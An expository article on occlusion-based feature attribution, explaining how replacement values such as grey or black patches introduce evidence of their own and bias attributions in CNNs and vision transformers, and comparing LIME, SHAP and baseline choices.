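# Occlusion and omission in feature attribution, and the evidence that replacement values add

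## How occlusion measures what an input contributes

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The parts might be patches of a photograph, words in a sentence or entries in a patient's record. Occlusion is one of the older ways to compute these scores and probably the easiest to understand. It replaces one part of the input with something else, runs the model again, and takes the change in the output as that part's contribution. Anyone who can run the model on edited inputs and record the outputs can use it, without access to the model's internals.

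Few models accept an input with a part missing, so the person doing the measurement has to replace that part with something else, and the replacement may itself count for or against a class. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, named this side effect "introduced evidence". An exact definition of the measurement helps show where it comes from.

### The occlusion score

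A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to classes, and its features are the separate pieces of information it takes in. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give an example from the Titanic passenger list, a standard practice dataset. Their classifier takes in three features (sex, age group and class of travel) and returns a probability of survival. For one woman in third class it returns 67%, compared with a starting probability of 32% before any features are considered. Only her sex raises the probability. Being an adult lowers it slightly, and travelling third class lowers it more.

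Image classifiers often have hundreds of classes. The last layer of such a network computes one number per class, the class score or logit, which can be positive or negative and as large as you like. A function called softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

A third common scale is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. The Titanic passenger's log-odds rise from about −0.75 to about 0.71.

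With any of these as the output $f$, the occlusion score of a region $r$ is

$$a_r = f(x) - f(x_{r \leftarrow b})$$

$x$ is the original input, and $x_{r \leftarrow b}$ is the same input with region $r$ replaced by the reference value $b$, which much of the literature calls the "baseline". A positive score means that the replacement lowered the output for the class, while a negative score means that the output rose because the original content gave the class a lower output than $b$ did.

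The choice of scale can change how important a patch looks. Suppose that covering a patch in one picture lowers a probability from 0.999 to 0.990, and covering a patch in another lowers it from 0.500 to 0.491. Both patches score 0.009 in probability, but in log-odds the first scores 2.3 and the second 0.04. A softmax probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose a network has only two classes, "dog" with a score of 4 and "ball" with a score of 2, so that "dog" has a probability of 0.88. If a replacement leaves "dog" at 4 but raises "ball" to 4, the probability of "dog" drops to 0.50. The patch then looks important for "dog" on the probability scale, even though the score for "dog" did not change.

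### The sliding grey square

The best-known form of occlusion comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). They wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or just relying on its surroundings. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which passes small filters across an image. They had trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 classes.

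The experimenter first runs the network on the intact image and records the probability of the correct class, then covers one corner with a grey square and does the same again. This is repeated with the square in each new position. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square by a fixed step, left to right and top to bottom, until it has covered the whole image. Plotting each probability at the square's position gives a heat map, in which low values mark the regions whose covering hurt the prediction most. Subtracting each probability from the one for the intact image gives the occlusion scores.

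The experimenter chooses the size of the square and the step. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-pixel square with a step of 16 fits into 13 positions per row, so the whole map takes 169 runs of the network. Halving the step raises that to 625. A small square gives a finer map but may cover too little of an object to change the network's output, which is a serious limitation.

In one of Zeiler and Fergus's three pictures, a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face. A second map shows the most probable label for each position of the square, and when the face is covered and the ball is in view, the label becomes "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map near the top of the network responds to text on the bodywork, but the final output is most sensitive to the wheel. In the third picture, the strongest feature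 map responds to human faces, but the output depends on a dog. So a pattern that strongly activates a unit inside the network is not necessarily what the prediction depends on, and measuring how occlusion changes the output is a direct way to check.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model was localising objects within the scene. That seems right for these three pictures, but they are too few to estimate how often the model does this.

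The idea is older than the grey square. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a version for tables of data in 2008, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe how it works. It handles one feature at a time. Instead of one fixed replacement, the feature runs through its possible values while everything else stays as it was, and the model's average prediction over those values stands for "feature unknown":

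$$a_i = f(x) - \sum_v w_v\, f(x_{i \leftarrow v})$$

The weights $w_v$ sum to 1. They can be equal, or they can follow how often each value occurs in the data.

### Important compared to what?

The occlusion score can change with the replacement even when the model, passenger and feature stay the same. The model gives the earlier Titanic passenger 0.67. Suppose it would give the same record 0.20 (an invented number) with "male" in place of "female". Replacing her sex with "male" then gives an occlusion score of 0.47. Averaging the model's outputs for the two values with equal weights gives a score of 0.67 − 0.435, or about 0.24. If the data hold four men for every woman and the weights match that ratio, the score is about 0.38.

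The choice of reference value can change even the sign of an input's contribution. For example, if a credit model adds one point for every $1,000 of income, the income of an applicant who earns $40,000 contributes 40 points against a reference value of zero, but −15 points against an average income of $55,000. It is correct to say that her income helped her in the first comparison and hurt her in the second. Calling an input "important" therefore has no definite meaning unless the reference value is stated.

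Occlusion applies ordinary counterfactual reasoning to a model's inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect it with what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which people judge an event's influence by imagining that it had not happened, and with John Stuart Mill's "method of difference". They caution that occlusion identifies causes of the model's output, which may have nothing to do with what causes the outcome in the world. For example, a classifier that has learned to use a hospital's patient numbers will have large occlusion scores for them.

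Surveys of the field now treat the comparison as part of the definition. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction into per-feature contributions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method needs a reference point, whether or not its users acknowledge it. They list all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image among the common choices. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that a heat map should be presented with its assumptions stated.

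### Why not just leave the part out?

Omission would mean running the model with part of the input absent and nothing in its place. This is impossible for most models, though it would seem to remove the need for a reference value.

The most obvious obstacle to removing an input is that a model usually takes a fixed number of them. The network of Zeiler and Fergus takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Each filter in its first layer spans 7 by 7 pixels, so it has 147 weights, each of which multiplies one incoming number. Without one of those pixels, three of the weights have nothing to multiply. A later, fully connected layer takes 9,216 numbers and has weights for each.

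Convolutions alone can handle pictures of different sizes, since the same filter can pass over a larger or smaller one, but they need an unbroken grid of pixels. Removing a patch from the middle leaves a hole, and closing it would push together pixels that were never neighbours. Cropping away the margins does leave an unbroken grid. Dabkowski and Gal use crops this way in one of their tests, but because most image classifiers accept only one size, they had to stretch each crop to fit without preserving its proportions. This changed the size of everything left in the picture, and often its shape.

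Setting a feature to zero means it adds nothing to the sums in the first layer, but the network still processes that zero as an ordinary value. Its meaning depends on how the data are encoded. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every picture before it entered the network, so a zero there stands for an average pixel, roughly a dull grey. In a network that takes raw brightness values, zero is black, and in a column of Celsius temperatures it is the freezing point of water. None of these means "unknown", and an ordinary network has no separate symbol for that. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives black pixels and special tokens as typical placeholders, and describes them as approximations that attribution methods have to use because true removal is so often infeasible.

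Another way to remove a column is to delete it from the training data, train a new model on what is left, and compare the two models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this in earlier work from 2009, training a new classifier for every subset of the features, before they switched to averaging over values. One objection is the amount of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. A more serious objection is that the new model may rely on different columns from the original. Suppose a credit model has two columns for the same income, one in dollars and one in euros, and uses only the dollar column for income. A model retrained without that column will use the euro column and predict just as well. The comparison would put the dollar column's contribution at zero, even though the original model depends on it completely. Zero may be a fine answer if the question is whether the data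 needs the column, but occlusion is supposed to explain the model.

Some models can make predictions when features are missing. Naive Bayes, the method behind the Titanic example, combines one factor per feature, so leaving a feature out means leaving out its factor. A decision tree that reaches a question about a missing feature can follow both branches and average the results, weighted by the share of the data that went each way. Developers can also train a network on inputs with parts blanked out at random, so that it learns to treat a blank as missing and not as a value. Covert and colleagues distinguish a zero that a model has learned to treat as missing from a zero inserted without such training.

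### When two parts do the same job

Even with a reference value that everyone accepts, covering one part at a time can go badly wrong. Take a model with two inputs that returns the larger of them:

$$f(a, b) = \max(a, b), \qquad a = b = 1, \qquad \text{reference value } 0$$

Suppose a model computes $\max(a, b)$ and both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Replacing $a$ with 0 leaves the output at $\max(0, 1) = 1$, so the occlusion score of $a$ is 0. By symmetry, the score of $b$ is also 0. Replacing both inputs with 0 lowers the output to 0, so the score of the pair is 1. Occluding one input at a time therefore makes each appear to contribute nothing, even though together they account for the whole output.

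Štrumbelj and Kononenko used nearly the same case, the logical expression "1 OR 1", to criticize the one-feature-at-a-time methods of 2008. Averaging over one input's possible values does not help there, because the other input is still 1 and so the result is 1 either way. The same problem can occur with a photograph of two dogs, because the grey square never covers both.

Occlusion can also give inputs too much credit. If the model returns the smaller of the two inputs, replacing either one takes the output from 1 to 0. Each input therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, although the output never changes by more than 1.

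The remedy is to remove groups. Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and the same rule divides a prediction among features. Start with every feature at its reference value, restore the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change it brings. Then average over all possible orders. In the example, if $a$ comes back first the output rises from 0 to 1, and $b$ then adds nothing. If $b$ comes first, $b$ gets the 1 and $a$ gets nothing. The average is 0.5 each. For $n$ features the general formula is

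$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ have their original values. The attraction of the Shapley value is a proof that no other rule meets the following conditions together: the contributions sum to the total change in the output, features with identical effects get identical credit, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the contributions for the sum of two games are the sums of the contributions for each.

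Sharing out the change among the inputs still requires a reference. Štrumbelj and Kononenko let unknown inputs take the values 0 and 1 with equal weight. With both inputs unknown, OR is true three times out of four, which leaves a change of only 1/4 to share, so each input gets 1/8 instead of 0.5.

Two widely used methods remove inputs in groups. One is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It cuts a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random groups of patches and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. For text, it removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME cannot handle a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Every patch has the sepia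 tone, so this is an extreme case of redundancy.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction, using Shapley's rule to divide the credit among the features. Computing these values exactly requires a model run for every subset of the features, so a practical version, KernelSHAP, estimates them from a sample of subsets with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

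These methods are closely related. Covert and colleagues prove that LIME's regression, without the penalty that keeps its explanations short, returns Shapley values under one choice of weights and plain occlusion scores if all the weight goes to the intact input and the inputs with a single part missing. The methods differ mainly in how many kinds of incomplete input they take into account.

Removing groups of patches deals with redundancy, but it also makes the result depend more heavily on the replacement values. Occlusion with a small square leaves most of the picture unchanged, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to groups of every size. For a picture divided into 50 patches, half the weight therefore falls on comparisons in which at least 25 patches are grey.

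### Three choices behind every method

There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreements are hard to argue about when each method is presented as a whole, without separating the choices that make it up.

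Covert and colleagues identified 26 methods that work by removing features, and showed that three choices specify each method. The first is how to remove features. The second is which behaviour of the model to explain, usually a single prediction, but it can also be the error on one example or on a whole dataset. The third is how to summarise the effects, for instance by removing parts one at a time or by computing Shapley values. The choices are independent, so any combination is possible, and the researchers mixed them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

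| Method | How it removes a part | What it explains | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets it to zero or grey | One prediction | Removes one part at a time |
| Prediction difference analysis | Averages over values that are likely given the neighbouring parts | One prediction | Removes one part at a time |
| LIME for images | Sets it to a default such as grey | One prediction | Fits a linear model |
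| KernelSHAP | Averages over values drawn from the data | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Feature ablation | Trains a new model without it | Error over a dataset | Removes one part at a time |

Occlusion and prediction difference analysis differ only in the first column, the removal step, so any difference in their results for the same picture comes from that step. Occlusion and KernelSHAP differ in two columns, so a difference in their results could come from either.

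The framework also sets a minimum standard for removal. The output must not depend on what the removed part contained, so two inputs that agree on everything retained must give the same result. Blurring fails this standard because a blurred mountain is still recognisable, and Covert and colleagues accordingly say that blurring does not fully remove anything. Covering the part with a grey, black or green square meets the standard, but the three colours can give the same region three different scores.

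## How a replacement value adds evidence of its own

Covering a region of an image removes the original content and puts something else in its place, and the occlusion score combines the effects of both changes. Dabkowski and Gal encountered this problem in 2017 while trying to define which part of an image a heat map should mark. They defined the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that can be classified confidently on its own, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In their photograph of seals, part of one face with whiskers is sufficient for the classifier to be over 90% confident in "seal". The destroying region is much larger because it has to include all the evidence for seals.

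Dabkowski and Gal list blurring, painting with a constant colour, adding noise and cropping as ways to remove part of an image, and they argue that each method also introduces new evidence. In their example, the classifier may treat a patch of constant green as evidence for grass, which can raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe".

They don't work through the other methods, but each could go wrong. A strong blur resembles fog, and noise resembles gravel or rough cloth. Cropping adds no foreign pixels, but enlarging the crop changes the size of what is left. This may have affected one of Dabkowski and Gal's baselines, in which they cropped ImageNet pictures to a central box with half the area and enlarged it. The classifier GoogLeNet did slightly better on the correct class with these crops than with the whole pictures. By the logic of occlusion, the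 margins of an average photograph count slightly against its correct label. The margins may indeed contain distracting things, or larger objects may just be easier for GoogLeNet to classify.

### Evidence lost and evidence introduced

Write $f(x_{\setminus r})$ for the output that the model would give if region $r$ were truly absent. Adding and subtracting this number splits the occlusion score into two parts:

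$$\underbrace{f(x) - f(x_{r \leftarrow b})}_{\text{measured drop}} = \underbrace{\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r})\bigr)}_{\text{evidence lost}} - \underbrace{\bigl(f(x_{r \leftarrow b}) - f(x_{\setminus r})\bigr)}_{\text{evidence introduced}}$$

Both parts refer to the class whose output $f$ gives. Introduced evidence is positive if the replacement value favours that class and negative if it counts against the class.

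A toy giraffe detector shows the split in numbers:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{shape} + 1 \times \text{green}$$

Here "shape" is 1 if a giraffe's outline is visible and 0 otherwise, and "green" is the fraction of the frame that is green. In a picture where the giraffe fills half the frame and grass fills a fifth, the score is 2 + 0.2 = 2.2. Painting the giraffe's half green reduces the shape term to 0 and raises the green fraction to 0.7, so the score falls to 0.7, a drop of 1.5. Removing the giraffe without adding anything would leave only the grass, with a score of 0.2 and a drop of 2.0. The green paint adds 0.5 to the score, so occlusion understates the giraffe's contribution by a quarter.

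The error can be much worse. If the weight on green were 5 instead of 1, painting over the giraffe would raise the score from 3 to 3.5. Occlusion would then give the giraffe a negative attribution, as if it were evidence against "giraffe".

With a real network, we can observe only the measured drop. A drop of 1.5 could mean that 2.0 of evidence for the class was lost and 0.5 introduced, that 1.5 was lost and nothing introduced, or that 1.2 was lost and 0.3 introduced against the class. Trying more colours gives only the differences between replacements. If a brown patch gives a drop of 2.0 where the green one gave 1.5, then green introduced 0.5 more than brown, but we still don't know whether brown introduced any. To find out, we would need $f(x_{\setminus r})$, which an ordinary classifier cannot compute.

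I would not call that number a hidden fact either, because even the toy detector needed a decision about what absence means. I measured green as a fraction of the whole frame. If I had measured it as a fraction of the half that is still visible, it would be 0.4, and the drop from pure removal would be 1.8.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) give a real example of this ambiguity in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Another attribution method had marked the back bumper of a truck as important for the label "truck". When they perturbed a box around the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. The increase could have occurred because the bumper counted against "truck" or because the altered patch counted for it.

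The same split applies when researchers replace the value of a component inside a network instead of a patch of the input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects "deletion" and "spoofing".

### How an empty patch of sky becomes important

The green paint made an important region look less important. With softmax, a replacement value can also make a region look more important than it is, as in the earlier case of the dog and the ball, and this error can distort a whole heat map. Suppose that a picture has a score of 2 for "giraffe" and 0 for "maze", with no other classes, so that "giraffe" has a probability of 0.88. Covering a patch of empty sky removes nothing relevant to giraffes, but the hard edges of the patch add 2 to the score for "maze". Both classes are then at 2, the probability of "giraffe" falls to 0.50, and the sky gets an occlusion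 score of 0.38. Covering the giraffe with the same patch would take its score to 0 and "maze" to 2, which lowers the probability of "giraffe" to 0.12 and gives the animal an occlusion score of 0.76, only twice that of the empty sky.

The amount the patch adds to "maze" depends on where it goes. A black square has strong edges against a bright sky and hardly any against a dark tree, so the added amount varies across the picture and can change the ranking of the regions. If it were the same everywhere, it would raise every region's score equally, and the giraffe would still stand out.

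Recording the class score instead of the probability removes this error, since the score for "giraffe" stayed at 2 when the patch covered the sky. It doesn't remove the effect of the green paint, which changed the giraffe score directly.

### Colour, outline and optimised masks

Replacements add evidence in at least three ways: through the replacement value, through the edges and shape of the mask, and, when an algorithm designs the mask, through patterns that exploit weaknesses of the model. We distinguish them because they need different remedies.

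The effect of colour is the easiest to isolate, because the same content can be removed with the same mask in different colours. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They covered more and more square patches of ImageNet pictures in random order and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which would be 1 for a network that was always right however much they covered. The area was 0.181 with black patches and 0.240 with grey ones. Black masks often led the network to label the prairie grouse, a brown bird, as a black grouse, and the bee-eater as a kite or a vulture. Colour can also help the correct class by accident, as when a black mask covers black sunglasses.

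The same experiments show that the arrangement of the patches matters. Covering the most important parts of a picture first should make accuracy fall fastest. It did when Balasubramanian and Feizi cut the pictures into irregular segments that follow the image content. With black masks, the area was 0.124 for the most important segments first and 0.395 for random order. With square patches the result was reversed, at 0.340 for the most important first and 0.181 for random order. They explain that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, whereas the important squares tend to lie next to each other and merge into one blob. This explanation fits well with the fact that the reversal occurs only with squares.

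A mask that follows an object's outline can also reveal what it hides. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects exactly along their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask has the same colour and area but not the object's outline, and it leaves parts of the object in view, so accuracy should be clearly higher with it. For sunglasses, the gain was unusually small under black or grey masks. For T-shirts, the network sometimes did better with a shirt-shaped patch over the whole shirt than with parts of the shirt in view.

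Masks become still more troublesome when an optimisation algorithm draws them. To find a smallest destroying region, Fong and Vedaldi let an optimiser choose, for each pixel, a value $m$ between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep). In its simplest form the optimiser minimises

$$\lambda \sum_u \bigl(1 - m(u)\bigr) + f_c\bigl(x_m\bigr)$$

where $u$ runs over the pixels, $x_m$ is the edited picture, $f_c$ is the output for the class and $\lambda$ sets the price of deleting. The objective rewards any fall in $f_c$, whether it comes from evidence lost or from introduced evidence against the class. A mask with one value per pixel has 50,176 free values on a picture of 224 by 224, which leaves plenty of room to draw.

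Dabkowski and Gal give an extreme example. They multiply a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat" by an optimised mask. A person can barely see the changes, but the classifier no longer recognises a tabby cat. The two parts of the measured drop are usually hard to separate, but here they are easy to tell apart. Almost every detail of the cat remains, so hardly any evidence is lost, and nearly all of the drop comes from the pattern that the mask introduced. The mask is therefore useless for explaining why the classifier labelled the original photograph "tabby cat".

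Fong and Vedaldi found similar patterns in their own masks. One mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another was supposed to delete a pole but put sharp marks in the sky instead. Constant colours and noise produced these artefacts more easily than blur did, because they allow sharp contrasts.

An optimiser can exploit introduced evidence in the other direction too, when its task is to keep as little of the picture as possible while preserving the label. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, show a photograph of a barn for which an unconstrained mask draws an artificial barn of its own. They measure the problem with a "hallucination score":

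$$\text{HS} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the masked picture but not in the original}}{\text{edge pixels in the original}}$$

If the original image has 1,000 edge pixels and the masked version adds 300 new ones, the score is 0.3. On 500 random ImageNet images, unconstrained masks scored extremely high, while masks forced to be smooth scored close to zero. Forcing masks to be smooth therefore prevents most of the new edges, but a mask can still add evidence through colour. A soft-edged green patch, for example, would also score close to zero and could still suggest grass.

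### What black patches do to a ResNet

These examples show that replacement values can add evidence, but not how much that evidence matters in ordinary use. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) made the main measurement in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They used the name "missingness bias" for the systematic shift that replacement values for missing pixels cause in a model's predictions, and they looked for a network that doesn't need replacement values.

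Their candidate was the vision transformer, or ViT. It cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes a code for the patch's position. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, in which each token's new value is a weighted average over all the tokens:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

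In the sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, $v_j$ is the content of token $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its weight in the output for token $i$. The sum works for any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could delete a patch by dropping its token after adding the position codes. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, nothing fills the gap, and the weights adjust to sum to 1 again. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third is dropped, the other weights become 0.625 and 0.375. Dropping a token is omission, whereas replacing a patch with black is occlusion.

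Jain and colleagues mainly compared a ResNet-50, in which they blacked out the removed patches, with a small vision transformer, ViT-S, in which they dropped the corresponding tokens. The networks are similar in size, with 26 and 22 million parameters respectively. They trained both on ImageNet and tested them on 10,000 of its validation images, removing patches at random, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. For both networks, they ranked the patches using a saliency map from a standard ResNet-50.

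A picture of a flatworm shows the typical result. Depending on which patches were blacked out, the ResNet classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. The transformer's prediction either stayed "flatworm" or changed to "sea slug".

The same thing happened across the whole set. ImageNet's classes are about equally common in the test pictures, so a good classifier should predict each class about equally often. When half of each picture was blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread out.

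When the least salient patches are removed first, lost content is a less plausible explanation for changed predictions. The ResNet's predictions still changed quickly, whereas the transformer kept most of its predictions even after large parts of the image were removed. Jain and colleagues also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to compare each new label with the original. With a quarter of the image masked, the ResNet's new labels were already largely unrelated to the original ones.

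Replacing black with the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per picture or a random colour for every pixel gave much the same results. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the reduction was partly because a blurred region still shows some of what was there. The bias was also smaller with very large patches. The pattern held for other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and Inception-v3.

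Jain and colleagues also ran a test close to what a developer might do. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still found the same other objects. The ResNet's list of objects changed more than the transformer's. A developer who used black patches to measure the ResNet's reliance on people would probably overestimate it.

### From wrong predictions to wrong explanations

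LIME removes random groups of patches and fits a linear model to the outputs, so it depends on these predictions. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight replacement colours, made by setting each of the red, green and blue channels to zero or full, and used 1,000 masked copies per picture. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the patches that LIME ranked highest, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either.

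For the ResNet, explanations made with different colours agreed little better than random ones. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which is a similarity of about 0.05. Two people could explain the same prediction with the same method, one using red and the other blue, and get almost unrelated answers.

Their version of LIME fitted the class score, not the softmax probability. So switching from probabilities to scores does not fix the method, even though it would have fixed the empty-sky example.

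The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly because dropping a token uses no replacement colour that could be varied. Their agreement is therefore not evidence of whether they are right.

A better check is to remove the $k$ highest-ranked patches and see how quickly the prediction changes. If an explanation ranks the patches that matter highest, removing them should change the prediction sooner than removing random patches. Jain and colleagues compared four rankings for each network: LIME's explanations of that network, of a network with the same architecture trained from a different random start, and of a network with the other architecture, plus a random order.

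On the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. Black patches disrupt the ResNet so much in any position that it matters little which patches are blacked out. The ResNet's explanations may still have been better than random, because a test that uses black patches could not have distinguished a good explanation from a random one. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's optimisation method also did no better than random on the ResNet. On the transformer, the network's own explanation did best and its twin's came next, while the ResNet's explanation and the random order changed few predictions.

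### What the comparison of two networks can show

Jain and colleagues' main comparison changes the network and the method of removal together. On its own it cannot show that dropping tokens is what helped, because the transformer may simply be less sensitive to damaged pictures. Their additional experiments change fewer things at a time:

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with black patches, ViT-S with black patches | Network and its training recipe | Much less bias in ViT-S |
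| ViT-S with black patches, ViT-S with dropped tokens | Method of removal | Less bias with dropped tokens |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-50 retrained on pictures with half the patches black | Training data | The retrained network keeps its predictions much longer |
| ViT-S, ViT-S retrained with half the tokens dropped | Training data | Little difference |

A good part of the original gap remains when both networks get black patches, so dropping tokens does not explain that part. Convolutions are not the whole problem either, since a ResNet trained with black patches handles them far better, and its LIME explanations then beat random ones in the removal test. The trouble seems to come largely from showing a network inputs unlike its training data. But retraining has the same drawback here as it had for deleted columns, because it produces a different model from the one under study.

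More recent work shows that transformers are not immune when the experimenter uses black patches. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. With irrelevant patches blacked out and the tumour still visible, its prediction changes to "healthy". The paper measures the bias, following Jain and colleagues, as a shift in how often the model predicts each class:

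$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

$p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after random masking. If a model classifies 50% of the intact scans and 90% of the masked ones as healthy, the bias is about 0.37. The bias is zero if the shares do not change.

This measure has two weaknesses. It misses errors that cancel out, so a model would score zero if masking switched as many of its predictions from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy. It can also count a sensible response as bias, because "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the mask covers the tumour. The paper partly addresses the second weakness by not masking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be, and the shift towards "healthy" persists.

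Dropping tokens avoids black patches, so no replacement colour can mislead the network, and the retraining result suggests that a reduced set of tokens is not very strange to it. But the surviving tokens keep their position codes, so the network could in principle still detect a gap in the shape of a pair of sunglasses. There is also no independent standard for how much a prediction ought to change when half the picture is gone. Stability can't serve as that standard, because a network that ignored its input would be perfectly stable under any kind of removal. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) therefore goes further than the evidence when it states that one can discard tokens entirely without causing missingness bias.

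The 2026 paper also tested XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and has built-in support for records with empty entries. On two medical datasets, one on breast cancer and one on fetal heart monitoring, leaving the entries empty still produced more bias than filling them with the average value.

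## Choosing a neutral reference value

A reference value is neutral if filling a gap with it gives the model no evidence for or against any class. No known colour does this for every picture and every network, and the results with black and grey patches suggest that none exists. Many researchers still fill gaps with a simple value, for good reasons.

### The case for a simple replacement

Covering a patch with grey tests the network in use, whereas retraining it on incomplete pictures would produce a different network. It also requires no other model. If a generative model filled the gap with a plausible background, an odd attribution could come from either the classifier or the generative model, and the experimenter would have to find out which.

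"Against grey at half brightness" also fully specifies the comparison, so anyone who has the model can repeat the measurement and get the same number. They can check whether grey is neutral by giving the network an all-grey picture. If the network classifies it as "maze" with high confidence, then grey biases that network towards "maze" and is not a neutral reference for it.

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) call a reference static if every input gets the same one, and deterministic if repeated runs give the same one. A constant value is both, which makes attributions comparable between inputs. If income contributes 12 points to one applicant's credit score and 5 to another's, both relative to the same average income, the gap comes from the applicants and the model. With a different reference for each applicant, part of the gap could come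 from the references.

This defence works best when the person asking the question specifies the comparison. An applicant who asks why her score is lower than average has already chosen the average as the reference. Someone who asks why a model labelled a photograph "giraffe" hasn't asked for a comparison with a grey image, so using grey as the reference for pictures needs another justification.

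### What each replacement leaves in and adds

Black and mean grey both erase a region's content completely. Black makes a harder edge against most surroundings, and ResNet-50 performed worse with black than with grey in Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests. Both leave a flat patch with a sharp outline, which is rare in photographs.

Fong and Vedaldi prefer blur because they want deletions to resemble changes that could happen to a real photograph. They replace each pixel with a Gaussian-weighted average of its surroundings, with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels. This removes whiskers and lettering but keeps colours and large shapes. Dabkowski and Gal name seashores and mountains as scenes that remain recognisable after blurring. If a network still classifies an image as "seashore" after the coast has been blurred, the coast may have been unimportant, or enough of it may have remained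 to recognise.

Noise gives every pixel its own random value. This destroys colours and shapes but adds the kind of fine detail that blur removes. A random flat colour creates the same edges as black or grey, but it changes from run to run, so no single colour determines the result.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) also considers the opposite extreme, a replacement as far from the original as possible. Every dark pixel becomes white and every bright pixel becomes black, so a dark silhouette is still visible as a white one. This replacement fails Covert and colleagues' requirement that the output not depend on what the removed part contained, and Sturmfels and colleagues themselves say that it doesn't really represent missing information.

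### The blind spot

Every constant reference has a further problem, which a linear model with one pixel is enough to show. Let the pixel's brightness $x$ run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the model multiply it by a weight $w$. Replacing $x$ with the reference $b$ gives the attribution

$$a = wx - wb = w(x - b)$$

A black pixel with weight $w = 3$ scores 0 against a black reference, −1.5 against grey ($b = 0.5$) and −3 against white. Each score is correct for its reference, but someone who sees only the heat map made with the black reference would wrongly conclude that the model ignores this pixel.

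The reference can also change which pixel looks more important. If we add a white pixel with a weight of 1, it scores 1 against a black reference, while the black pixel scores 0. Against a grey reference, the white pixel scores 0.5 and the black pixel scores −1.5, so the black pixel now has the larger effect.

Sturmfels and colleagues studied this blind spot with integrated gradients. This method changes the whole picture gradually from the reference $b$ to the original $x$ and adds up how steeply the output responds to each pixel along the way:

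$$a_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + t(x - b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

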